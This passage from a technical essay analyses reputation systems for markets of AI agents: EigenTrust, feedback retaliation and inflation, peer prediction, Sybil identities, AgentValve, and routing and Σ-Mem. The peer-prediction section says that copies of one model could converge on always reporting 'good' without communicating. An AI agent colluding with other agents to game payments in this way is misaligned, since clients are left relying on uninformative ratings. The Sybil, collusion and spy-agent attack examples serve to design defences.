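Substituting the second equation into the first gives P = 0.2/0.424, or about 0.47, and B is then 0.34. The other two equations give about 0.10 for X and 0.08 for Y.

The colluders, X and Y, hold much more trust than P gives them. In each round, about 0.038 (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.47) flows from P to X. X and Y pass this trust back and forth, losing a fifth of it per round, so it stays with them for five rounds on average and they hold about 0.19 in total. If X had rated P instead of Y, X would have scored 0.04 and Y nothing.

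| Share returned, *a* | P | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

With *a* at 0, trust leaks from P to X and never comes back, so the colluding pair ends up with everything.

#### Who chooses the pre-trusted agents

A larger *a* weakens the colluders, but it also gives more influence to P, and so to whoever chose P. If that person had chosen X instead and the ratings were the same, X would score 0.56, Y 0.44, and P and B zero. If they had chosen both P and X, the colluders would hold 59% of the trust.

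Kamvar and colleagues warn that pre-trusted agents must not belong to a colluding group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. They leave other ways of choosing to future research. Designers may be a reasonable choice in a file-sharing network, which they have no reason to damage. In a market for paid work, the operator may have a reason to favor some contractors because it owns them or charges them fees. Even an excellent newcomer gets no score until a chain of ratings connects it to the pre-trusted agents.

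A could calculate its own scores with itself as the only pre-trusted agent. Nobody else would then choose the pre-trusted agents for A, but agents would no longer share a single score for each contractor, and A would learn nothing about contractors it can't reach through a chain of ratings starting with its own.

EigenTrust scores also depend on which agents calculate them. In the secure version, several other agents calculate each agent's score, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that a colluding group could influence the results if it made up more than 40% of the network.

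#### Colluders that do good work

In simulations where 40% of the agents colluded and always supplied fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest agents' mistakes. Without pre-trusted agents, collusion greatly raised the malicious agents' trust scores.

Colluders did the most damage when half of the files they supplied were genuine. In that case, 28% of download requests returned a fake.

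Malicious agents were even more effective when they divided the work. Some acted as spies, supplying only good files and using the reputation they earned to recommend partners that supplied only fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, the group achieved about 5,000 downloads of fake files, twice as many as colluders achieved when each supplied both good files and fakes.

The spies exploited EigenTrust's central assumption, that agents who do good work also report honestly. TRAVOS avoids this assumption by judging raters on their reports rather than their work. A could combine the two ideas by keeping one score for how well B totals invoices and another for how well B's recommendations turn out, and weighting B's opinions only by the second.

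### Silence, retaliation and inflation

Even a perfect way of combining reports cannot correct for reports that nobody submits. Suppose a contractor succeeds on 80% of its jobs. If every satisfied client reports but only half of the dissatisfied ones do, 89% of the reports about the contractor will be positive.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, found signs that many eBay traders gave feedback in return for receiving it. At the time, eBay showed each rating as soon as a trader submitted it. About 70% of traders left feedback. If they had decided independently, both sides would have done so in 49% of transactions, but the actual figure was 64%.

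eBay sellers also returned criticism. In more than 85% of the cases where both sides left problematic feedback, the seller rated second. Sellers who answered a negative rating with another typically did so within a day. A buyer who expected this had good reason not to leave a negative rating. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions, yet 67% of rated users had entirely positive records.

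They compared two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. With blind feedback, neither side saw the other's rating before submitting its own. The second remedy kept the open system but let buyers add a separate rating of the seller, which the seller could not see before responding.

| | Open feedback | Blind feedback | Added buyer-only rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers leaving feedback | 80% | 68% | 77% |
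| Sellers leaving feedback | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Gain in market efficiency over open feedback | – | 16% | 27% |

Buyers criticised mediocre goods more readily under both remedies, but only the 27% gain was statistically significant. Blind feedback made ratings more honest, but it also gave people less reason to leave them because they could no longer hope for a good rating in return. eBay adopted the buyer-only rating.

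Letting traders withdraw ratings can cause further problems. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) reports that, in laboratory markets, an option to withdraw negative ratings led traders to rate strategically and reduced trust. A trader can use a negative rating as a bargaining chip if both sides can later agree to remove it.

Ratings can also drift upwards without any threat of retaliation. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market that already used blind feedback. From early 2007 to May 2016, workers' average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 out of 5, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%.

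The researchers attribute more than half of the rise to lower standards rather than better work. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in stars. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

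The platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers and other employers could not see. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that usually hid who had given which rating. The private ratings began to rise at once. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, given this anonymity. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to harm workers' prospects.

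Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating is damaging, so employers become reluctant to give that too. A should therefore compare a rating with others from the same period. On this platform, a rating of 4.5 was well above average in 2007 but below average in 2016.

Inflated ratings may still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Even rare complaints can help distinguish good sellers from bad ones. If good sellers receive a complaint on 1% of sales and bad ones on 10%, both have records that look excellent, but 78% of the good sellers will get through 25 sales without a complaint, compared with 7% of the bad ones. This works only while bad sellers receive more complaints than good ones, and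 retaliation and inflation both make that less likely.

### Paying for honest reports

Paying agents for reports can make reporting worthwhile, but a flat fee rewards a false report as much as a true one. Huynh and colleagues describe an early proposal by Jurca and Faltings in which brokers buy reports from agents and sell reputation information back to them. Under the payment scheme, agents that report incorrectly lose money over time. Agents can report only that another agent cooperated or that it cheated.

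Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report. It relies on one rater's experience being evidence about another's.

Suppose half of all contractors are good and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are bad and succeed 30% of the time. A client whose job went well should expect another client of the same contractor to have had a good result with a probability of 0.75. A client whose job went badly should put it at 0.375. The market converts each report into the matching prediction, *q*, and pays

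$1 − (*y* − *q*)²

where *y* is 1 if the other client reports a good job and 0 if it reports a bad one.

| First client's report | Other client reports "good" | Other client reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $0.94 | $0.44 |
| "Bad" | $0.61 | $0.86 |

If the other client is honest, a client whose job went well expects $0.81 for saying so and $0.67 for lying. One whose job went badly expects $0.77 for telling the truth and $0.63 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, because nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

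Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so are always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad". If every client always reports "good", each earns $0.94, and a client that honestly reports a bad job earns $0.61. If every client always reports "bad", each earns $0.86. Both strategies pay more than honesty, which earns $0.79 on average, even though their reports contain no information about the contractor.

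Independent checks can break such an agreement. If the market rechecks 5% of jobs and fines clients for false reports, a fine of more than about $6.56 would make it unprofitable to call a bad job "good" just because everyone else does. The checks have to be reliable, though, and a market that could cheaply recheck every job would not need the reports.

The payments must also outweigh any outside reward for lying. Here honesty earns only 14 cents more than a lie, so a competitor could buy a false report for 15 cents. To make honesty worth more than a $10 bribe, the market would have to multiply every payment by about 71. Bolton and colleagues point out that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser do not consider retaliation, which is another outside incentive. The market also needs a good estimate of how many contractors are good and how often each kind succeeds, or the payments may reward the wrong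 report.

### When the raters are software

False reports clearly carry over to software, as Ye and Steinhardt's simulations showed. Collusion should also be easier when one owner controls many raters.

Not reporting may be less of a problem, since a program can submit a report after every job with almost no effort. But a client with an excellent contractor may still prefer to keep it secret, because recommending it would help competitors and could raise the contractor's price.

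The studies of retaliation and inflation involve people, so they don't show whether language-model agents behave the same way. Retaliation is possible under ERC-8004 because feedback is public as soon as a client submits it. Two agents that want to rate each other without seeing the other's rating could each publish a hash of their rating and reveal the rating only after both hashes are public.

An agent may rate others leniently even if it has no wish to spare their feelings, because its model may have picked up the habit from human reviews or from training to be agreeable. A model update could also change its standards suddenly. An operator can test for such changes by having the agent rate the same set of old jobs every month. If the ratings rise, the agent has become more lenient.

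Shared errors are probably a bigger problem among software raters than among people, because many agents run on the same few models. If ten raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their opinions is only about as accurate as averaging 1.8 independent ones. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) warns that agreement among language-model agents may reflect shared errors. The paper's system helps a central model decide which agent's answer to use by recording how reliable each agent has been on similar tasks and which agents tend to be right or wrong together. In one test where the reliable agent changed, the system raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46% to 71%, though this figure does not separate the effects of the two records.

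Σ-Mem's record of shared errors gains no information from a question that every agent gets wrong. For each question, it gives an agent +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts the group's average. If every agent is wrong, all the results are zero. Σ-Mem also needs an outside source to establish which answers were correct.

Peer prediction has a similar weakness with copies of one model. Two copies may give the same wrong verdict on an invoice because they share a blind spot, and the market would pay both as if they had confirmed each other's honest observations. They could also settle on always reporting "good" without communicating, since each can work out what the other is likely to do. Choosing raters with different models and owners would make both problems less likely, if the market can verify which model each rater uses.

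## New, discarded and fake identities

Contractor D replaced a supplier's bank details with its own in two of its 20 jobs. If agent A finds out and stops hiring D, D's owner can return under a new name, and A will see a newcomer with a Beta score of 0.5. A therefore cannot punish an agent more severely than it treats newcomers, because the agent can gain by starting again.

This makes it hard to choose a starting score. If genuine newcomers do 90% of their jobs well, 0.9 is the most accurate choice, but then every agent that has fallen below 0.9 would do better under a new name. A starting score of 0.1 removes most of that incentive, but it also means that A treats honest newcomers like known cheats.

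### Why honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how badly a community has to treat newcomers when new names are free. In the model, players meet in random pairs each round, and everyone can see the history of every name. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

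If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a player who misbehaved can return as a newcomer and avoid this punishment. The community can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway.

Suppose α is 0.1, so an established player has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round. It gains 1 by cheating a partner. To deter cheating, being new again must lower its expected payoff in the next round by at least 1/0.9, or 1.11. If established players cheat newcomers with probability *q*, being new lowers a player's expected payoff by (2 − α)*q*, because a newcomer risks losing dues and cannot yet collect them. So *q* must be at least 1.11/1.9, or 0.58. At that value, newcomers lose 0.05 on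 average in their first round, while established players earn 1.06.

Each time a newcomer pays, it loses 2 and the established player gains only 1. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is 0.95 in this example. Players who stay get some of their dues back from later newcomers. A player who leaves after one round gets nothing back, so the system is hardest on honest agents with only occasional business.

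Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than always penalizing newcomers. Penalizing them only after a round in which somebody misbehaved would make almost no difference, because if 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without one.

They also find that slow starts, where newcomers play for low stakes, are less efficient than having newcomers pay dues to established players. This is an argument for A to ask new contractors for a discount instead of giving them only tiny jobs. But every round of the model has the same stakes. A $2 discount would not compensate A for a stolen $5,000, so small first jobs still make sense when a contractor could do serious damage.

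Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, cites a field experiment by Resnick in which a well-regarded seller earned 8.1% more under its established identity than under new ones. If an agent had to complete 50 jobs to rebuild its reputation, and each would have paid $10 under its old identity, losing a premium of that size would cost it about $37. That might deter petty cheating, but not the theft of a $500 payment.

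### One owner with many names

An owner can also run agents under many names at once and have them praise one another. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a trusted authority, a computer on a network cannot in practice verify that two names belong to different parties.

The only direct proof is a task that one party could not do alone. A could, for example, give every name a different computing puzzle and a minute to solve it. Douceur shows four ways around such tests:

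- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If A tests names at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for every test and pass any number of them.
- If A accepts any name that ten accepted names vouch for, an attacker with ten accepted names can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If 100 honest agents run their tests at different times and A requires ten vouchers, even an attacker with minimal resources can get ten names accepted.

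To rule out fake identities, all participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test every name at the same moment. Each name would also need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in large networks. They look no more realistic for agents, since one owner may use a laptop while another rents 1,000 servers for an hour.

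A trusted authority could solve the problem by giving each party only one identity. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for doing this. In practice, the authority needs costly manual or in-person checks and must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Why copying defeats a symmetric score

A might instead look for a formula that fake identities can't influence. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no formula in a large class has this property.

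A reputation function takes a graph of who trusts whom, and how much, and gives each agent a score. It is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on its position in the graph, not on its name. It is rank-Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its ranking by creating extra identities and choosing whom they trust. The theorem is that no symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof, except those that always give every agent the same score.

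Suppose clients A and R both trust B, but only R trusts C, and the function ranks B above C. C's owner creates four identities and copies the whole graph:

| Original links | Links that C's owner creates |
|---|---|
| A trusts B | A′ trusts B′ |
| R trusts B | R′ trusts B′ |
| R trusts C | R′ trusts C′ |

Swapping every agent with its copy leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give B′ the same score as B. C's owner was in second place and now controls an agent tied for first, without any new ratings from real clients. The trick works on any symmetric function that ranks some agent above another.

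Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if an agent can add only one extra identity, so copying the whole market isn't always necessary. The functions it rules out include PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages.

EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents break the symmetry. No link leads from them to the copied half of the graph, so that half gets no trust. But a fake identity can still raise an agent's score. In the earlier EigenTrust example, X raised its score from 0.04 to 0.10 by rating Y instead of P, and Y could have been a fake identity that X's owner created.

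### Trust as a flow

Flow-based functions measure trust from one agent's point of view. Each link from one agent to another is like a pipe with a limited capacity, and A's trust in C is the largest flow the pipes can carry from A to C.

Suppose the pipes from honest agents to C have a total capacity of 5. C can create thousands of identities and connect them with enormous pipes, but everything that reaches them must first pass through the pipes into C, so none of them can score higher than C could have alone. Loiseau calls a function with this property value-sybilproof.

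This does not protect the ranking. If A gives C a capacity of 5 and B a capacity of 2, and C gives B 10, then B scores 7 (2 directly and 5 through C) and ranks above C. C can take the lead by withdrawing its trust in B, which lowers B's score to 2.

PathRank prevents this as well. It ranks agents by the shortest path from A, with stronger trust counting as a shorter step. If B is closer to A than C is, B's shortest path can't run through C, so C can't lengthen it. But PathRank ignores all other paths, so ten independent recommendations may count no more than one. According to Tang, reputation systems that are harder to manipulate tend to use less of the available information. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can resist Sybil identities, work without a trusted party and be generally applicable all at once.

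Flow-based trust also excludes honest newcomers until someone A trusts, directly or indirectly, links to them. A market therefore needs a way to admit newcomers.

### Ways to admit newcomers

An entry fee can replace dues. If a new name costs more than a cheat can gain by using it, A can trust newcomers from their first job. The market could share the fees among existing members, so each gets back about as much as it paid. However, Friedman and Resnick point out that members who leave early would lose money and others might stay only to collect fees.

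If the market keeps the fees, they exclude some honest newcomers. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, losing the same amount of money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. With the payoffs above, the fee must be at least 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and returning under a new identity, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 in the whole game.

A deposit is cheaper for honest newcomers than a nonrefundable fee because they get it back when they leave. But it has to cover whatever an agent could steal before anybody notices. A contractor that can finish 2,400 jobs worth $10 each before the first complaint would need to deposit $24,000, which costs $100 a month at 5% annual interest. If a client limits unfinished work to $200, a $200 deposit is enough to cover that client's losses. Someone also has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and a wrong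 decision could ruin an honest newcomer.

Penalties become harder to design when participants can pledge the same deposit to more than one service, as some blockchain networks allow. Chitra, Penna and Schneider prove in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* that no rule for forfeiting deposits in these networks can deter both attackers who keep some of their identities out of an attack and attackers who use several identities in it.

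Escrow lets a newcomer work without a deposit if it is willing to wait for payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8183, a draft standard in which a client funds a job in advance and a third-party evaluator assesses the result. Escrow protects the client's payment, but not the bank details or private data that the client shares with the contractor. It also fails if the contractor's owner secretly controls the evaluator.

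A market could instead verify who owns each agent, so that a cheat needs a new person or company for each new identity. This excludes honest owners who lack the right documents, and a determined cheat can still set up several companies. Sponsorship involves less paperwork because an established agent vouches for the newcomer. To keep sponsors from vouching for fake identities, the market has to penalise them when their newcomers cheat. Sponsors will then favour agents they already know, which makes it harder for a good newcomer without contacts to find a sponsor.

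### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) combines entry fees, sponsors and flow limits in a blockchain payment system. Each agent trusts certain others with a limited amount of money. Agent A can pay agent C only if the unused trust along the paths from A to C covers the price.

Suppose A trusts B with $50 and B trusts C with $20. A can then pay C up to $20. When A does so, a smart contract transfers the money and reserves $20 of trust on both links, so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on A's feedback:

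- After positive feedback, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth $20 from A to C.
- After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, it releases the trust but adds nothing.
- After negative feedback, it deletes $20 from both links. A's trust in B falls to $30, and B's trust in C falls to zero.

The main guarantee applies to any division of the agents into honest and dishonest ones:

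money at risk ≤ total trust on links from honest agents to dishonest ones

The money at risk includes payments still awaiting feedback and any others the contract would accept at that moment. If two links worth $10 each lead into a group of cheats, honest agents have at most $20 at risk, whether the group has four identities or 10,000. Even if the cheats trust one another with millions, payments from outside still have to cross those two links.

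New contractors get their first link from TrustRoots, which are agents that the system assumes to be honest. A contractor pays a non-refundable fee, and a TrustRoot extends the same amount of trust to it, up to a preset budget. A $20 fee supports $20 of unfinished work, and the contractor can use that trust again after each satisfactory job. A cheat that pays $20 and steals $20 only breaks even, provided the victim gives negative feedback in time.

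#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the money at risk at any one moment, not the total that cheats can steal over time. If a victim misses the feedback deadline, the cheat's link recovers and the cheat can steal the same amount again. Positive feedback also raises the limit, so after $1,000 of satisfactory sales, a contractor can have $1,000 of new trust from its customers and then cheat them all. AgentValve therefore doesn't stop a patient cheat, but it ties the amount the cheat can steal to the amount it has sold honestly.

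The system also depends on whoever chooses the TrustRoots, much as EigenTrust depends on whoever chooses the pre-trusted agents. A dishonest TrustRoot could give trust to any number of cheats.

Malicious buyers can also do damage, because a false complaint deletes trust on every link along the path. If paths can have up to ten links, dishonest buyers can destroy at most $9 of trust between honest agents for each dollar they pay honest agents. A buyer can also tie up trust by repeatedly withholding feedback until the deadline. Zhang and colleagues leave a remedy for this to future work.

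#### Tests on Ethereum data

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026. When they added up to 10,000 fake (Sybil) identities to selected parts of the network, the money at risk stayed within the original limit. Under two simpler rules, which set spending limits by the number or value of positive ratings, the money at risk grew 10,000-fold. The simpler rules had no defence against fake identities, so the comparison mostly confirms that the software implements the theorem.

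In a sample of 100 ordinary payments, 44 were impossible because the network did not contain enough trust between the two agents. Fifty went through when each payment could use up to eight paths of at most ten links each, and 41 went through when the limit was four paths of at most six links each.

Zhang and colleagues expect this to improve as markets grow. In a synthetic network of 8,192 agents, all 100 sample payments went through under the looser limits. But every agent in that network had six outgoing links, while the Ethereum network had only about 1.5 per agent.

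A payment over a single direct link cost $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. Such payments could be common, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data repeated an earlier one between the same two owners.

### What a verified name establishes

The Agent Name Service (ANS), proposed in 2025 and modelled on the internet's domain name system, is a directory where agents can look up each other's addresses and public keys. An agent's name can include its provider, its version and the kind of work it does. A registration authority checks each applicant before a certificate links its name to its key, so other agents can detect an impostor answering under that name.

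Like any other credential, the certificate doesn't show that an agent behaves well, because the authority checks the agent's identity and not its work. An entry that lists D as an invoice specialist may just be the description D's owner gave.

A verified name also does not show how many other names the owner has. If the authority checks only that the owner controls an internet domain, the owner can buy more domains for a few dollars each or create any number of subdomains for free. A should therefore treat all agents under one domain as a single source when it counts reports.

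### Which entity carries the record

A new version of B may have a new ANS name, and A has to decide whether B's record should also apply to the new version. A record can describe a single running copy, a model version, the operator who chooses the agent's instructions and tools, or the legal owner.

| Record attached to | Most useful for predicting | How to escape a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Faults in that copy's memory or settings | Start another copy |
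| Model version | Ability at a type of task | Switch to another model |
| Operator | Care and honesty in running agents | Register as a new operator |
| Legal owner | Honesty across all of the owner's agents | Set up another company |

Records that cover more agents are usually harder to escape, and they can reveal patterns that don't show up in separate records. Suppose an owner runs 50 agents, and each does 20 good jobs and then steals one payment. Each agent still has a Beta score of 0.91, and a client might take its single failure for a mistake. A single record for the owner would show all 50 thefts, which would be much harder to dismiss as mistakes.

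But broad records can also be unfair. If one operator tells its agent to steal, other operators using the same model should not lose business. A large company's new agent might inherit an excellent record from agents that do unrelated work, while an equally good agent from an independent developer starts with no record.

A can avoid much of this if each entry names the model version, settings, operator and owner. A can then count misread currencies against the model version and settings, and stolen payments against the operator and owner. AgentValve attaches trust only to individual agents, so an owner whose agent is caught cheating can start again with a new agent by paying another fee.

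### Accountability without a public name

A public record that lists the legal owner of every agent can reveal private facts about the owners as well as the agents' conduct. If a person's agent bought medical tests or legal advice, anyone who read its job history would find out. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity, and that whistle-blowers and political dissidents need it too.

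Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually fails because people can throw identities away, not because the identities are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one pseudonym. Ford made a similar case against Facebook's real-name policy in *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015).

Friedman and Resnick describe a way to do this online, using a certificate that each person can get only once for a given market:

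1. The person creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and disguises the public key with a random number.
2. The person sends the disguised key to a certificate provider and signs the request with their real identity.
3. The provider checks that the person has no earlier certificate for this market, then signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
4. The person removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the new public key.

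The provider knows that the person has a certificate, but not which one. It might guess by watching for the next new pseudonym, so people should wait a random time before using theirs. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players who trust only holders of these certificates can sustain full cooperation without dues or entry fees.

The certificate could cover all the agents that one person runs in a market. Those agents would then share one record, and the owner could not escape it by starting another agent. But people might sell or lend their certificates, and companies would need a separate system. Old mistakes would also have to expire, since otherwise an owner with a bad record could never start again.

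If an agent's owner uses a pseudonym, a cheated client has nobody to sue, which matters more for larger jobs. A market could accept pseudonyms for small jobs but require owners to give the platform their legal names for larger ones. The platform would disclose those names only in a dispute.

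## Choosing partners, assigning tasks and weighting votes

Agent A scores contractor B at 0.86 and contractor C at 0.75. If both charge the same, A can expect more from B on the next batch of invoices, but C can be the better choice if it charges less. If a good batch is worth $10 to A and a bad one is worth nothing, A expects to gain about $4.60 from B at a price of $4 and $5.50 from C at a price of $2.

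*DRF* (2025), a framework for scheduling tasks among language-model agents, favours agents with a high reputation and a low cost. Tomašev and colleagues suggest filtering by reputation first, so that A compares prices only among contractors it trusts enough for the job.

Clients that read the same public scores will also tend to choose the same contractor. If 50 clients all hire B, its queue grows, and its trouble with foreign currencies damages 50 sets of accounts. *DART* (2026) therefore tracks each agent's workload as well as its reputation and skills. It calculates workload as the total complexity of the tasks in an agent's queue divided by the agent's capacity. This helps with queues, but a platform may still need to cap any one contractor's share of the work to limit the damage from a single fault.

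### Giving newcomers a chance

If A always hires the contractor with the highest score, B would have to fail its next four batches in a row before A tried C again.

Thompson sampling is a standard way to avoid this. Before each job, A draws a random success rate from each contractor's Beta curve and hires the contractor with the higher draw. B's curve has parameters 19 and 3, and C's has 3 and 1. The chance that C's draw falls below any value *y* is *y*³, so the chance that B wins is the average of B's draw cubed:

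19/22 × 20/23 × 21/24 ≈ 0.66

C therefore gets about 34% of the jobs at first, which is also the chance that C is the better contractor. Its share rises to 42% if it succeeds at its first new job and drops to 11% if it fails.

An agent with 74 good jobs out of 98 has the same score as C but would get only about 10% of the jobs in competition with B. A already knows that agent well, so A would learn less from hiring it again. A rule based only on the score would treat that agent and C alike. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, makes an agent's chance of getting a task depend on a moving average of its past performance, which doesn't show how many jobs the agent has done.

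On A's current estimates, a job is 11 percentage points less likely to succeed if it goes to C instead of B, so sampling gives A about four fewer successful jobs per 100 at the start. That is probably worthwhile if A has hundreds of batches left, but not if it has two.

A simpler rule adds one standard deviation to each score and hires the contractor with the higher total. B's total is 0.935 and C's is 0.944, so A gives C the next job. If C fails, its total drops to 0.80 and A goes back to B. The Wilson lower bound subtracts for uncertainty instead of adding for it, so A would never give C the jobs that could lengthen its record.

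Rules that favour agents whose reliability is uncertain also attract fake agents. Suppose ten newcomers with no record join B and C in the market. Under Thompson sampling, B's initial share of A's jobs falls from 66% to 22%, and with 100 newcomers it falls below 0.5%. An owner who registered 100 names could take almost all of A's work for a while and steal from A. A should limit trials to a fixed share of jobs, such as one in 20, and treat all the new agents of one verified owner as a single newcomer. It should also choose trial jobs that are easy to check and can't do much damage.

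### Matching agents to tasks

A single overall ranking also overlooks specialists. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examined the published results of 14 agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps. The best agent overall completed 48.8% of the tasks. Sending each app's tasks to the agent with the best record for that app would have raised this to 54.2%, and choosing the best agent for each task would have raised it to 79.8%. Xia and Wang chose the agents and measured the gain using the same results, so a real router would probably gain less. On a harder set of tasks, choosing by app raised the average score by only one point out of 100.

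In their simulations, task-specific scores were most useful when agents differed greatly, had done few jobs of each kind, and tended to be good at related tasks. A router can then borrow evidence from one task to fill gaps in another. For phone tasks, it might count each note-taking task at a reduced weight, β:

phone score = (phone successes + β × note successes) ÷ (phone tasks + β × note tasks)

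This formula is seriously flawed because an agent with no phone tasks and one successful note task scores β ÷ β, or 1, whatever the value of β. In a test based on the AppWorld data, an attacker with perfect note-taking results and no ability to do phone tasks took over all the phone work. Limiting the number of note tasks that count doesn't help, because one successful note task is enough to score 1.

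Using an agent's score in a related task as its starting value, as suggested earlier for B's foreign invoices, has the same weakness, because an agent with no direct experience just gets its related score. It is safer to keep the two imaginary jobs of the Beta formula and add the borrowed evidence to them. With β at 0.1, one successful note task then raises a newcomer's phone score only from 0.50 to 0.52, while 24 raise it to 0.77.

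Xia and Wang propose ignoring an agent's record on other kinds of task until it has attempted at least one task of the right kind. In their test, this stopped the attack without disrupting the routing of tasks to honest agents. But an attacker that has completed 24 note tasks perfectly can attempt one phone task, fail it, and still get a score of 0.71 for phone tasks when β is 0.1.

### Σ-Mem

Feng and colleagues avoid fixed task categories altogether. Σ-Mem, which helps a central model choose among the answers of its peers (the other models), converts each question into a list of numbers, **φ**, scaled to length 1, so that similar questions get similar lists. For each peer it keeps a table, **M**, and updates it after every question:

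new **M** = γ × old **M** + η*c* **φφ**ᵀ

Here *c* is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, γ is a forgetting factor, and η sets the size of each update. The peer's reliability on a new question is **φ**ᵀ**Mφ**.

This reliability is a sum over the peer's past answers. Each right answer adds to it and each wrong answer subtracts from it, with less weight for older questions and for those less similar to the current one. Similarity is squared, so a question with a similarity of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as an identical one, and an unrelated question doesn't count. If B were a peer, its failures on foreign invoices would lower its reliability much more for the next foreign invoice than for a domestic one.

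A second table records which peers tend to be right or wrong together. If two peers usually succeed on the same questions, evidence that one is right raises the system's confidence in the other. This helps rank peers, but it doesn't reduce the weight given to agreement between two near-copies.

The system can use the memory in three ways:

- Steering: the central model judges each peer's answer while the memory shifts the model's internal activity, and the second table then adjusts the judgments.
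- Routing: the system picks the peer with the highest reliability before anyone has answered.
- Weighted voting: each answer gets the combined reliability of the peers that gave it.

#### When the reliable peer changes

Feng and colleagues tested Σ-Mem on 2,685 questions with three small models as peers, one chosen for mathematics, one for finding answers in documents and one for programming. To change which peer was reliable, they swapped answers between the strongest peer on each benchmark and a weaker one. In the CF@90 condition, they did this for 90% of the questions that the strongest peer answered correctly and another peer got wrong.

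The smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, kept choosing the peer it had favoured before the swaps. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with this model and with simpler methods.

| Method | No swaps | 50% swapped | 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model alone | 61.01% | 52.89% | 46.22% |
| Central model steered by Σ-Mem | 63.87% | 56.42% | 71.10% |
| Σ-Mem routing | 65.51% | 57.88% | 76.91% |
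| Beta score, forgetting factor 0.9 | 51.43% | 58.18% | 75.23% |
| Always the best single peer, chosen afterwards | 55.68% | 62.91% | 75.79% |

In CF@90, most of the gain from steering came from the peers' individual records, since steering without the table of related peers still reached 68.64%. But an ordinary Beta score beat steering both with and without the table. After the swaps, one peer was best on most questions, and a simple record of overall success was enough to find it.

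The task-specific memory was more useful when nobody had swapped the answers and each peer had its own speciality. The Beta score did badly in that setting because it was a single score per peer for all subjects, and was effectively based on only the last ten questions.

The 50% condition, in which half of the relevant history favoured the old expert and half the new one, was the hardest for Σ-Mem. Steering lowered the accuracy of all four larger central models, in one case from 66.15% to 63.17%. When the record is this mixed, A may do better to examine the answer than the history of the expert who gave it.

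#### Unfamiliar subjects

On six benchmarks covering subjects not used in training, steering improved the central models' accuracy in 27 of 30 cases. A plain majority vote of the three peers is a tougher baseline. It answered 59.1% of the 17,403 questions correctly, compared with 60.7% for routing, 60.9% to 61.0% for weighted voting and 59.9% to 61.3% for steering.

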